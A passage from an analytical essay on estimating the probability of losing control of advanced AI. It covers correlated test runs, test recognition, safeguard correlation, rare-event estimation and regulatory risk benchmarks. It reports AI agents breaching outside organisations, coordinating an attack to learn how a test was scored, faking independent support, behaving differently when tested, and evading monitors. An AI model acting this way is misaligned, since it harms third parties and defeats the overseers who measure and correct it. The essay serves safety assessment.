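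On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. Such counts can be converted to rates only if the developer also gives the number of runs, as AISI did. Even then, the rates would mostly describe testing. Bodkin and colleagues note that the recent high-profile incidents involved models that their developers had not released to the public.

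### Hundreds of agents, one event

The interval of 4% to 15% assumes that the runs are independent. The runs at AISI were not fully independent, because one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and left accounts and materials that later agents found and reused. AISI describes most of the 19 actions as part of a single sustained line of activity.

Statisticians can adjust for this if they know how strongly the runs influence one another. If runs come in groups of m and any two runs in a group have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth only about

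n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, which are invented figures, the 122 runs would be worth 33. The interval would widen to about 3% to 22%.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was far more extreme. It happened on 11–13 July 2026, during a test of OpenAI agents' hacking skill. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, which METR thought they did mainly to find out how the test was scored.

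Once the agents were sharing messages, the behaviour of one affected the others, so the incident may be closer to a single trial than to 1,200. Treating it as 700 failures in 1,200 independent trials gives a failure rate of 58% with a 95% interval of about 56% to 61%, which is too narrow. The same agents might all have behaved well in another week, and the developer could then have underestimated the rate. The 3/n rule, which also assumes independence, would give an upper limit of 0.25% after 1,200 clean runs, but those runs rule out almost nothing if the agents all behave well or badly together.

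OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, which would have justified treating their runs as independent. The statistics relied on that independence, but the system under test broke it, a problem that doesn't arise when testing pumps.

The incident also provides evidence of how quickly people notice a problem. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A developer that assumed its staff would detect a problem within hours would have to revise that input.

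### Tests that the model recognises

Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction from testing requires test cases that are representative of real use. For ordinary software, this mostly means choosing inputs carefully. That is not enough for an AI model, because it may be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises. Then

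measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% implies a true rate of 5%. Finding no misbehaviour also provides much less evidence, because only the unrecognised tests count. If the model recognises 99% of three million tests, the remaining 30,000 can rule out only rates above one in 10,000, whereas all three million would have ruled out rates above one in a million.

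The bias can also go the other way, because a model that thinks it is in a fictional exercise might attack a target it believes involves no real person. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed. If the agents thought the exercise was fictional, the 8% could overstate how often they would knowingly target real people. It would still be reasonable evidence of what they might do when they mistake reality for a test.

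Testers need r to correct a measured rate, and they estimate it largely by reading the reasoning that models write before acting. This reasoning is also their best evidence of intention. Willison reproduces a summary of the Mythos agent's reasoning in which the agent planned to make support from its own second account look independent. Someone who saw only the public messages could only have guessed at this plan.

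That source of evidence could disappear if a more capable model stopped writing its reasoning down, wrote it in a form people can't follow, or left out what matters. Testers would then see fewer signs of recognition and might mistake this for an improvement. If they thought r was 10% but it was 90%, they would correct a measured rate of 1% to 1.1%, although the true rate would be 10%.

### Safeguards that fail together

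Safeguards look easier to measure than tendencies, because a developer can stage attempts at misbehavior and count how many the monitor catches, without waiting for a model to misbehave on its own. Researchers have proposed testing the monitoring of AI research this way, by directing an AI system to sabotage experiments and checking whether the company's normal oversight detects it. They call this oversight red-teaming, and Bodkin and colleagues describe it.

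If the monitor catches 990 of 1,000 staged attempts, the developer may enter 1% as the probability that the safeguard fails. This is reasonable if real attempts resemble the staged ones. But if all ten misses were of one kind, a system that worked out which kind would get past the monitor every time. Against an intelligent opponent, the failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how much the opponent can learn about the monitor. Aircraft software doesn't face this problem, because the weather doesn't change in response to the software's weaknesses.

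Most developers would add a second safeguard, which reduces the risk a great deal if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined the equivalent idea in software, where several teams separately write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. In their example, three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would understate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

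There is good evidence that separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than independence would imply, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never spoke. They add that using several versions did improve reliability, but by much less than if the failures had been independent.

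AI monitors probably share weaknesses, especially when developers build them from similar models, so a deception that fools one is more likely to fool another. Testing can expose this connection when joint failures are common. Butler and Finelli show that testing can't rule it out at very low failure rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. A developer that reports a one-in-a-million risk from two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts is therefore assuming, not measuring, that the safeguards fail independently.

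Human review is also a safeguard, and it stopped the worst of the attempts at AISI. The institute writes that several were only narrowly stopped, through people's vigilance, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. People's attention can be measured, but it changes. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code was growing while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. A developer that measured its reviewers' performance in January might have a different probability of losing control by December, even if it had changed no policies.

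### Estimating what is too rare to see

If three million trials are too many, testers can try to focus on the requests where failures are most likely. Suppose a model misbehaves only on one unusual type of request. That type makes up one in 100,000 requests, and the model misbehaves on one in ten of those, so the overall rate is one in a million. A tester who knew the type and how common it was could run 1,000 requests of that type, see about 100 failures, and multiply the 10% failure rate by one in 100,000 to get a good estimate of the overall rate. This is a simple form of importance sampling, in which testers oversample the dangerous cases and then reduce their weight in the total.

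In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating how often very small language models would produce a particular word fragment in response to random input. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling worked best. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity did worse but still beat plain sampling.

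This is real progress in estimating the probability of rare events, but it depends on precise definitions of the event and of the mixture of inputs, and loss of control has neither. A computer can immediately check whether a model has produced a given fragment of output, but not whether several weeks of actions would end with people unable to regain control. Testers also have to find the dangerous types of request, and if they miss one, their estimate will be too low with no sign that anything is missing.

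In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic estimated the probability that a model would respond badly to each of a modest number of requests, then studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added more requests. The growth was regular enough to predict the highest probability among up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The behaviours they studied included power-seeking choices, which are closer to loss of control than word fragments are.

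Extrapolating by a factor of 1,000 would be valuable to a developer that can run thousands of tests and expects millions of requests. But Butler and Finelli caution that experiments can compare prediction methods only at failure rates high enough to observe, and the method that does best at those rates may not be the best at much lower ones. The forecasts also assume that the requests in use resemble those in the test and that the model behaves the same way on both.

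### Bounds from proof

A more ambitious approach would avoid sampling. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark, proposes that developers should be able to prove limits on the harm a system can do. This requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of breaking it stays below some bound.

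If this worked, it would give Tegmark the sort of number he wants without millions of trials, because a proof covers cases nobody has tested, including ones too dangerous to test.

The difficulty lies in the world model. Littlewood and Strigini observed of ordinary software that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and not to the product in the real world. They suggest treating this as a separate source of risk, and assuming as a precaution that the system fails whenever the description is wrong:

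P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

If a verifier proves that the first term is below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the bound on the total is still about 1%. For a system that controls one machine, engineers might reduce that second term a good deal. For a superintelligence that talks to people, the world model would have to cover how people respond to persuasion, and nobody has a theory of that which could support a proof.

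Proofs can also contain mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini hoped in 1993 that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but thought it did not yet do so for any. By 2011 the tools had improved, but the two complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. Without such records, developers have to guess the probability that a proof is wrong, too.

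*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets out a research programme and doesn't report a bound for any frontier model. Its methods may first be useful for individual parts of a system, such as a program that limits which computers an agent can contact. A proof that such a part meets its specification would improve one input to the chain, and perhaps make it the best supported input.

### Holding an average to a target

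Overman and Bayati adjust the system while it runs to keep the average harm near a level chosen in advance, rather than trying to estimate how often the system will do harm. Their method builds on conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that give guarantees without assuming much about the data.

At each step, an AI agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One is always a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. Weaker AI models, the overseers, score the same actions, and any action whose scores differ from the fallback's receives a penalty. The system chooses the action with the highest value of usefulness minus λ times the penalty. A large λ makes it cautious and a small one makes it bold. After each step it observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and updates λ:

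new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η sets how fast the system adjusts. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one harmful action, so the average rate of harm settles at about one action in 20.

The researchers tested the method on the 300 software problems. They secretly told the agent to plant a security fault in about half of its longest attempts, and had ten copies of a weaker model review the results.

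| Target | Faulty code accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The accepted rate stays close to the target, although the overseers are weaker than the agent and don't know what faults to expect. Safety greatly limited performance here. With a 1% target, the system solved only one percentage point more of the problems than it would have solved by always taking the fallback. In a second experiment, with text-based games that track unethical choices, a 5% target produced a rate of 6.2%. The researchers attributed this to too few steps for the average to settle.

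The mathematical guarantee is unusually strong in one respect. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent chooses:

average loss after t steps ≤ α + C/t

C depends on how much more cautious the system would have to become before it always chose the fallback. As t grows, the second term disappears.

The second term, however, is a problem for loss of control. Multiplying the bound by t gives an allowed total loss of αt + C. Even if the target α is zero, the bound permits up to C harmful actions while the system learns, unless the system starts out so cautious that it never leaves the fallback. If the target is above zero, the system becomes less cautious after each harmless step until something goes wrong, then becomes more cautious again. This is a sensible way to manage mistakes that people can repair, such as faulty code that a later review would catch.

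The method also requires losses to be detected. In the experiment, the researchers knew which code was faulty because they had requested the faults. Overman and Bayati show that delayed reports weaken the guarantee only slightly if the delay has a limit, with a delay of up to D steps adding D to C. But if a model escaped unnoticed, the system would count each later day without a reported loss as a success and allow more risk. The fallback must also be harmless, and doing nothing may cause harm once an agent is running part of a power grid.

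Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend monitoring those separately. A developer could reasonably use their method to keep its agents' unauthorised actions below a stated level, and the resulting record would be useful evidence about the agents' tendencies and the safeguards. The method could not cover an irreversible first failure, because the controller would detect the danger only after the loss had occurred.

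## How to state an answer when the inputs are very uncertain

Even with better tests, a developer would have to guess some of the inputs to the calculation, and those guesses could easily make the final probability a hundred times too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on such a number. Other researchers think it could still be useful if the developer shows how much of it comes from ignorance. They disagree about whether the developer should give a pair of numbers, a range, or a single probability that already allows for error.

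### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. The roll is random, while the hidden faces are fixed but unknown to the player.

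The player can give three different answers about the chance of a star. She knows of only one star among the six faces, so her evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls this Belief. She also knows that two faces are blank, so at most four could have stars, which gives a Plausibility of 4/6. If she assumes that the hidden faces resemble the ones she has seen, her estimated probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three hidden faces. If she could see the whole die, all three numbers would be the same.

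Lohn thinks far more of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from ignorance than from randomness. For example, researchers found that models kept up a deception 85% of the time in one set of tests. They can measure that kind of randomness, but they still don't know when a model would begin to deceive people in real use or how society would respond.

The distinction between randomness and doubt about the safety method also affects how risk adds up across releases. If a 1% risk per release came from independent randomness in each release, it could add up to about 33% over a decade with 40 releases. If it came from doubt about whether the safety method used for all of them works, the total would stay at 1%.

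### Two ways to reach 25%

Lohn proposes that each expert give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). He writes them as a "confidence triplet", [C, N, I]. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow from it:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25. An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and finds that a quarter of it points to catastrophe. An expert with the second knows almost nothing, but the little evidence she has favours safety by three to one. Her Belief in a catastrophe is 0.1%, while its Plausibility is 99.7%. A regulator who heard only "25%" from both experts wouldn't know that further research could change the second expert's mind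 completely.

Triplets might also show where two groups disagree. Lohn uses the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, and puts the estimates of its concerned and sceptical groups at 25% and 0.1%. With triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] respectively, the groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn thinks their Beliefs probably did differ, because the concerned group was swayed by cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one. But nobody asked the participants for triplets, so he can't measure the difference.

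The probability formula's weakness is that it leaves out ignorance. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would be just as reasonable, and would still give 25% for the first triplet but 49.9% for the second. The second expert's 25% is also sensitive to small changes in her evidence. If she found a little more evidence of danger and changed her triplet to [0.002, 0.003, 0.995], the formula would give 40%. A developer with so little evidence should report the triplet itself, because the probability depends mostly on the convention for treating ignorance.

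### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, evidence that no catastrophe will happen, or a mixture of the two.

Suppose one expert assigns 0.15 to catastrophe and 0.85 to safety, and another assigns 0.2 and 0.8. Their combined support is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports catastrophe and the other's supports safety. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest to sum to 1, so Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%.

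Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the two experts' values for each part of the triplet, takes the square root, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. He also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

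| Meaning of the remainder | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two opening statements can therefore produce a Belief from 3% to 32%. Most of that range comes from how the analyst interprets the remainder, which the experts could have explained if asked. The choice of rule matters less for Belief, but it can change Plausibility from 4% to 32%. Logarithmic pooling is probably best for specialists in AI risk, because they tend to read the same papers and reports, and the other two rules would count that shared evidence twice.

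When neither expert admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem for people who started at 50%, which can be a poor starting point. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two experts who gather independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started at 50%, each found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 10%. If they started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 50%. An analyst who has only the two 25% figures can't tell which combined probability is right.

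Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. He also warns that experts asked for Belief and Plausibility are still trying to quantify the unknowable. Their answers might be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice in estimating, and there are too few catastrophes to test this. His main aim is clearer communication, so he recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. A developer could answer those last two questions in words, so this modest recommendation holds despite the problems with the arithmetic.

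### Whether a decision needs one probability

A regulator eventually has to allow a release or block it. Suppose a release would bring 10 units of benefit and losing control would do 1,000 units of harm. On average, the release does more good than harm if the probability of losing control is below 1%. A Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% don't settle whether to allow the release, because 1% lies between them. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, conclude that the regulator needs a single probability in the end, because whatever it decides, it will be acting as if the risk were above or below 1%.

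They can also show that Belief is a bad guide to betting. For the die, Belief in a star is 1/6 and Belief in a blank is 2/6. A player who sold a ticket on each outcome at those prices, with the winning ticket paying $1, would collect 50 cents and always pay out $1. Judea Pearl, who formalised Bayesian networks, has often criticised Belief and Plausibility, though Lohn quotes him as saying they "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

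Bayesians can explain why a sensible person might hesitate to name a single probability. Someone might bet on an event only at odds that imply a probability of 1% or less, and against it only at odds that imply 10% or more. *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests that this gap protects the bettor against people who know more, because another person's eagerness to bet is evidence about the event. If the bettor had to choose one number, she could average the probabilities she might hold after learning what the other person knows.

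Analysts who study decisions under deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities, argue that a regulator can often choose well without them. It can look for an option that does reasonably well across the plausible estimates, rather than the best option under one of them. Suppose the risk from a full release is either 0.1% or 10%, and nobody can say which is more likely. A limited release would have a tenth of that risk but bring benefits of 7 instead of 10. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done.

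| Option | Net benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Net benefit if the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 9 | −90 | 90 |
| Limited release | 6.9 | −3 | 3 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The limited release has the smallest possible regret. A Bayesian would also choose it if she put the chance of the higher risk between about 2.4% and 70%, so the people involved don't need to settle on an exact probability if they agree that it falls in that range.

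The methods disagree more when someone adds an extreme possibility. If one possibility is that a full release makes loss of control certain while a limited release still carries a 10% risk, the limited release's largest regret rises to 93. Blocking the release then has the lowest maximum regret, even if almost everyone thinks the extreme case is very unlikely. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to judge which possibilities are too improbable to include.

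*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, recommends something similar. Bates thinks policymakers should prepare at least two strategies. They might give up much of the economic benefit of advanced AI to avoid a catastrophe if the risk turns out to be high, but could treat it more like the risk of a natural pandemic if it is low. He would also spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. That spending is hard to justify from a single average, which doesn't show how much of the risk could be removed by learning more. For example, two developers might both report a 5% risk, one because its safeguards fail at random and the other because there is a 5% chance that its design is fatally flawed. Only the second could remove most of its risk by checking the design.

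### Averages over several orders of magnitude

Bates reached his two-strategy advice by examining how uncertainty spreads through a chain of steps. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least partly expert, to estimate the probabilities in an adapted version of Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The question covered only catastrophes caused by a system that people had lost control of, so it is closer to the Compton constant than most surveys are. However, it counted a loss of control only if it was an existential catastrophe.

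When Bates multiplied the average answers for the six steps, he got 18.7%. He then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to examine why people have seen no signs of alien civilisations. A computer randomly picked one person's answer for each step, multiplied the six together, and did this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates gave 1.6% as his headline estimate.

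The results cluster at the low end because the product can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step, however likely the others are. If all six steps have a probability of 60%, the product is 4.7%. If four steps have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is at most 1.3%, even if the sixth is certain.

This explains the shape of the results, but not why the headline figure is as low as 1.6%. Bates writes that a simple average of the risks would be perhaps around 15%. He gets a much lower figure because he uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Very small values affect it far more than they affect an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean.

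Suppose a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to have a 0.01% risk or a 10% risk. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and the geometric mean is about 0.3%. If the regulator approved 1,000 separate systems in this position, half of each kind, it should expect about 50 losses of control, which matches the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean would imply only about three. The arithmetic mean is therefore the right one for deciding whether to accept a risk. Bates partly anticipates the objection, writing that people could argue about whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds and that he cares more about the whole distribution.

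The geometric mean has better support as a way to summarise experts' opinions. Its supporters usually apply it to odds instead of probabilities, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. *Aggregating forecasts* notes that using probabilities gives the same result once the geometric means for and against the event are rescaled to add up to 1. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If the second expert then lowers her figure to 0.01% because of strong new evidence, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.005%. The geometric mean of the odds reflects that evidence better, falling from about 1% to 0.3%.

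That is an advantage only if the second expert really knows something. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that one unreliable source can move the geometric mean by any amount, but can't move the average of many probabilities very much. The geometric mean of the odds can also give inconsistent answers. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The method gives every outcome about 32.5%, and the total is only about 97%. An analyst could scale the figures up to total 100%, but the answer for one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

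In the comments under that post, one reader described nine people who correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would wrongly make a ticket seem well worth buying. Another reader simulated experts who see the same evidence develop over time but stop watching at different moments, and found that averaging the logarithms of the odds usually worked better. He added that this method also did better than averaging probabilities on Metaculus forecasts. This is useful evidence about how to pool forecasts, but the Metaculus forecasts concern ordinary questions, and the evidence doesn't show that a regulator considering two possible levels of risk should act on their geometric mean.

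The geometric mean would also be easy to abuse. A company could greatly reduce its reported risk by adding to the panel one employee who is very confident that the system is safe.

Even the arithmetic mean can mislead if the analyst mixes different people's answers. Suppose one expert gives two steps a probability of 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the analyst picks the answer to each step separately, the average drops to 25%, because half of the chains now combine one expert's 90% with the other's 10%. Bates calls his method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are connected. SaferAI avoids this part of the problem by keeping each expert's answers together.

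### The chance that the calculation is wrong

No way of averaging the inputs can correct a mistake in the calculation itself, and Bostrom's warning was that for rare disasters the allowance for such mistakes often outweighs everything else. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the calculation is sound, then

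P(X) = P(X, if A) × P(A) + P(X, if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer's model gives a risk of one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1% if it does. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

or 11 in a million, of which about ten come from the possible flaw. If the developer improved its safeguards until the model gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about ten in a million.

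The chance of a serious flaw in the developer's calculation is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals give. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors should be higher. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers, but a model of how a superintelligence behaves would rest on much less established theory than work in either field.

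"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15, and a fisherman died from the fallout. The physicists understood the relevant theory, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Calculation errors can be as simple as confusing units, which is how NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

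Tegmark himself found a flaw of this kind in the safety case for a particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory. The case relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected the argument and concluded that the annual risk from colliders was below one in a trillion.

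One of the original analyses used about 30 steps to put the annual risk of a particular disaster at Brookhaven below two in a billion. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error. The probabilities claimed for Brookhaven's successor, the Large Hadron Collider, were much lower. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of the danger from black holes, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that as an overall probability, even if the physics is right.

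Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a mistake could just as well have made the estimate too high as too low. But when the reported figure is one in a billion, the true figure could be much higher and almost no lower. The allowance for error hardly affects large figures. If a developer reports a 10% risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw changes the total by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

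Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding on to it. Superintelligence is different because researchers have described several ways people could lose control of it.

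Their own argument might be flawed too, so they consider a 90% chance that readers should take a reported risk of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million. The average is still about one in 10 million, 100 times the reported risk.

The hardest number to choose is the risk if the safety argument is flawed. For a collider, general knowledge of physics might justify a low estimate. A developer of superintelligence can't rely on such knowledge, and many specialists would put the risk without a sound safety argument far above 1%. If it is 10%, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be less than 1 in 100,000 for the total risk to be below one in a million. Nobody has shown that any argument about AI safety is that reliable, so for now a developer that reports an overall risk of one in a million is claiming much more than its evidence can support.

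Independent arguments can make a safety estimate more reliable. The analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons for safety, each of which would matter only if the earlier ones failed. If a developer has two safety arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But arguments that rely on the same tests would probably share flaws, as would safeguards built from similar models.

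With Lohn's triplets, a developer can report its doubt without guessing how high the risk would be if its argument failed. If its model gives a probability of one in a million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the developer could count that chance as ignorance and report roughly [0.000001, 0.998999, 0.001]. The Plausibility of losing control is then about 1 in 1,000. But Lohn's formula for turning a triplet back into a probability leaves out ignorance, so it would give one in a million here, even though most of the danger could lie in the ignorance. A developer that reports a very small probability should therefore also publish the chance that its argument is wrong and the risk it expects in that case.

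## What level of risk would stop a release, and who would judge it

Even if a developer calculates a 0.1% probability of losing control of its next model and publishes every step, someone still has to decide whether 0.1% is low enough. Tegmark has not named a limit. Engels and colleagues cite US figures of one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft fatalities and one in 10,000 per year for reactor core damage as examples of numerical standards. They write that the country "requires" both, but the official documents they cite don't show that either figure is a requirement.

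### The aircraft figure

For aircraft, the MIT group cites *Aviation Safety* (2023), a progress report by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The report's only hourly figure is a goal of no more than 0.94 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in general aviation, which consists mostly of private and other small aircraft. The goal counts accidents, not deaths, and applies to the national fleet, so no individual aircraft has to meet it. The FAA pursues it largely through "non-regulatory" work with the industry.

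The agency set the target a little below recent levels, aiming to go from 0.98 in 2019 to 0.89 by 2028. Airlines have a separate target of 4.9 deaths per 100 million people on board. Halfway through the 2023 financial year, airlines and general aviation were both doing better than their targets, although general aviation had already had 81 fatal accidents.

This approach works where accidents are common enough to count. Nobody could use it to set a limit for superintelligence, because there is no yearly rate of losses of control to reduce. The certification rules for airliners, which do bind manufacturers, would be a better precedent, but even they set no numerical limit for software errors.

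### How the reactor figure became a benchmark

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, first proposed the reactor figure in 1980 as a trial goal. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, explains that the committee doubted anyone could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than one in 10,000 per year. Earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made the calculation too complicated. The committee therefore added a separate limit on the chance that a meltdown would release a lot of radioactivity.

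In 1983 the NRC adopted a core damage probability of one in 10,000 as a design objective for a two-year trial, but barred its use in licensing. The final policy of 1986 left the figure out and kept two objectives about deaths. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the surrounding population's risk of dying from cancer. In 1990 the NRC brought back the core damage figure as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The commissioners wrote at the time that risk assessments were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

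The MIT group cites *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a staff proposal to revise the policy. The proposal describes the safety goals as "not limits, but goals" and adds that they are not meant to be the sole basis for licensing a plant. The commissioners declined to issue the revision "at this time", as their secretary recorded three months later in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2001). They had already approved the benchmark in 1990.

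NRC staff still use the goals to judge whether regulations are strict enough. When they consider ordering improvements at existing plants, they also use core damage frequency to screen out changes that would add too little safety to justify a full study of costs and benefits. Under a new rule for advanced reactors, applicants must consider risk explicitly, but they may use probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method, or both, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). More could change soon, because the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations.

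An AI regulator could likewise use a number to test its rules instead of approving each model. If it estimated that models complying with the rules carried a risk of around 1% a year, it would know that the rules were too weak, even if it couldn't tell a model with a 0.5% risk from one with a 2% risk. This use is more modest than the one Tegmark has in mind, but it depends less on the accuracy of any one estimate.

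The reactor goals would also be a poor template because they don't cover sabotage. The NRC left it out because it had no basis for measuring that risk. An AI system that works against its developer is more like a saboteur than a broken pump, so the goals omit the kind of danger that worries AI researchers most.

The NRC also had trouble defining what it wanted to limit. Its 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million years per reactor, without defining "large." Staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any version would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives about deaths. The commissioners let them stop. Loss of control is probably harder to define than a release of radioactivity.

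### Limits proposed for AI

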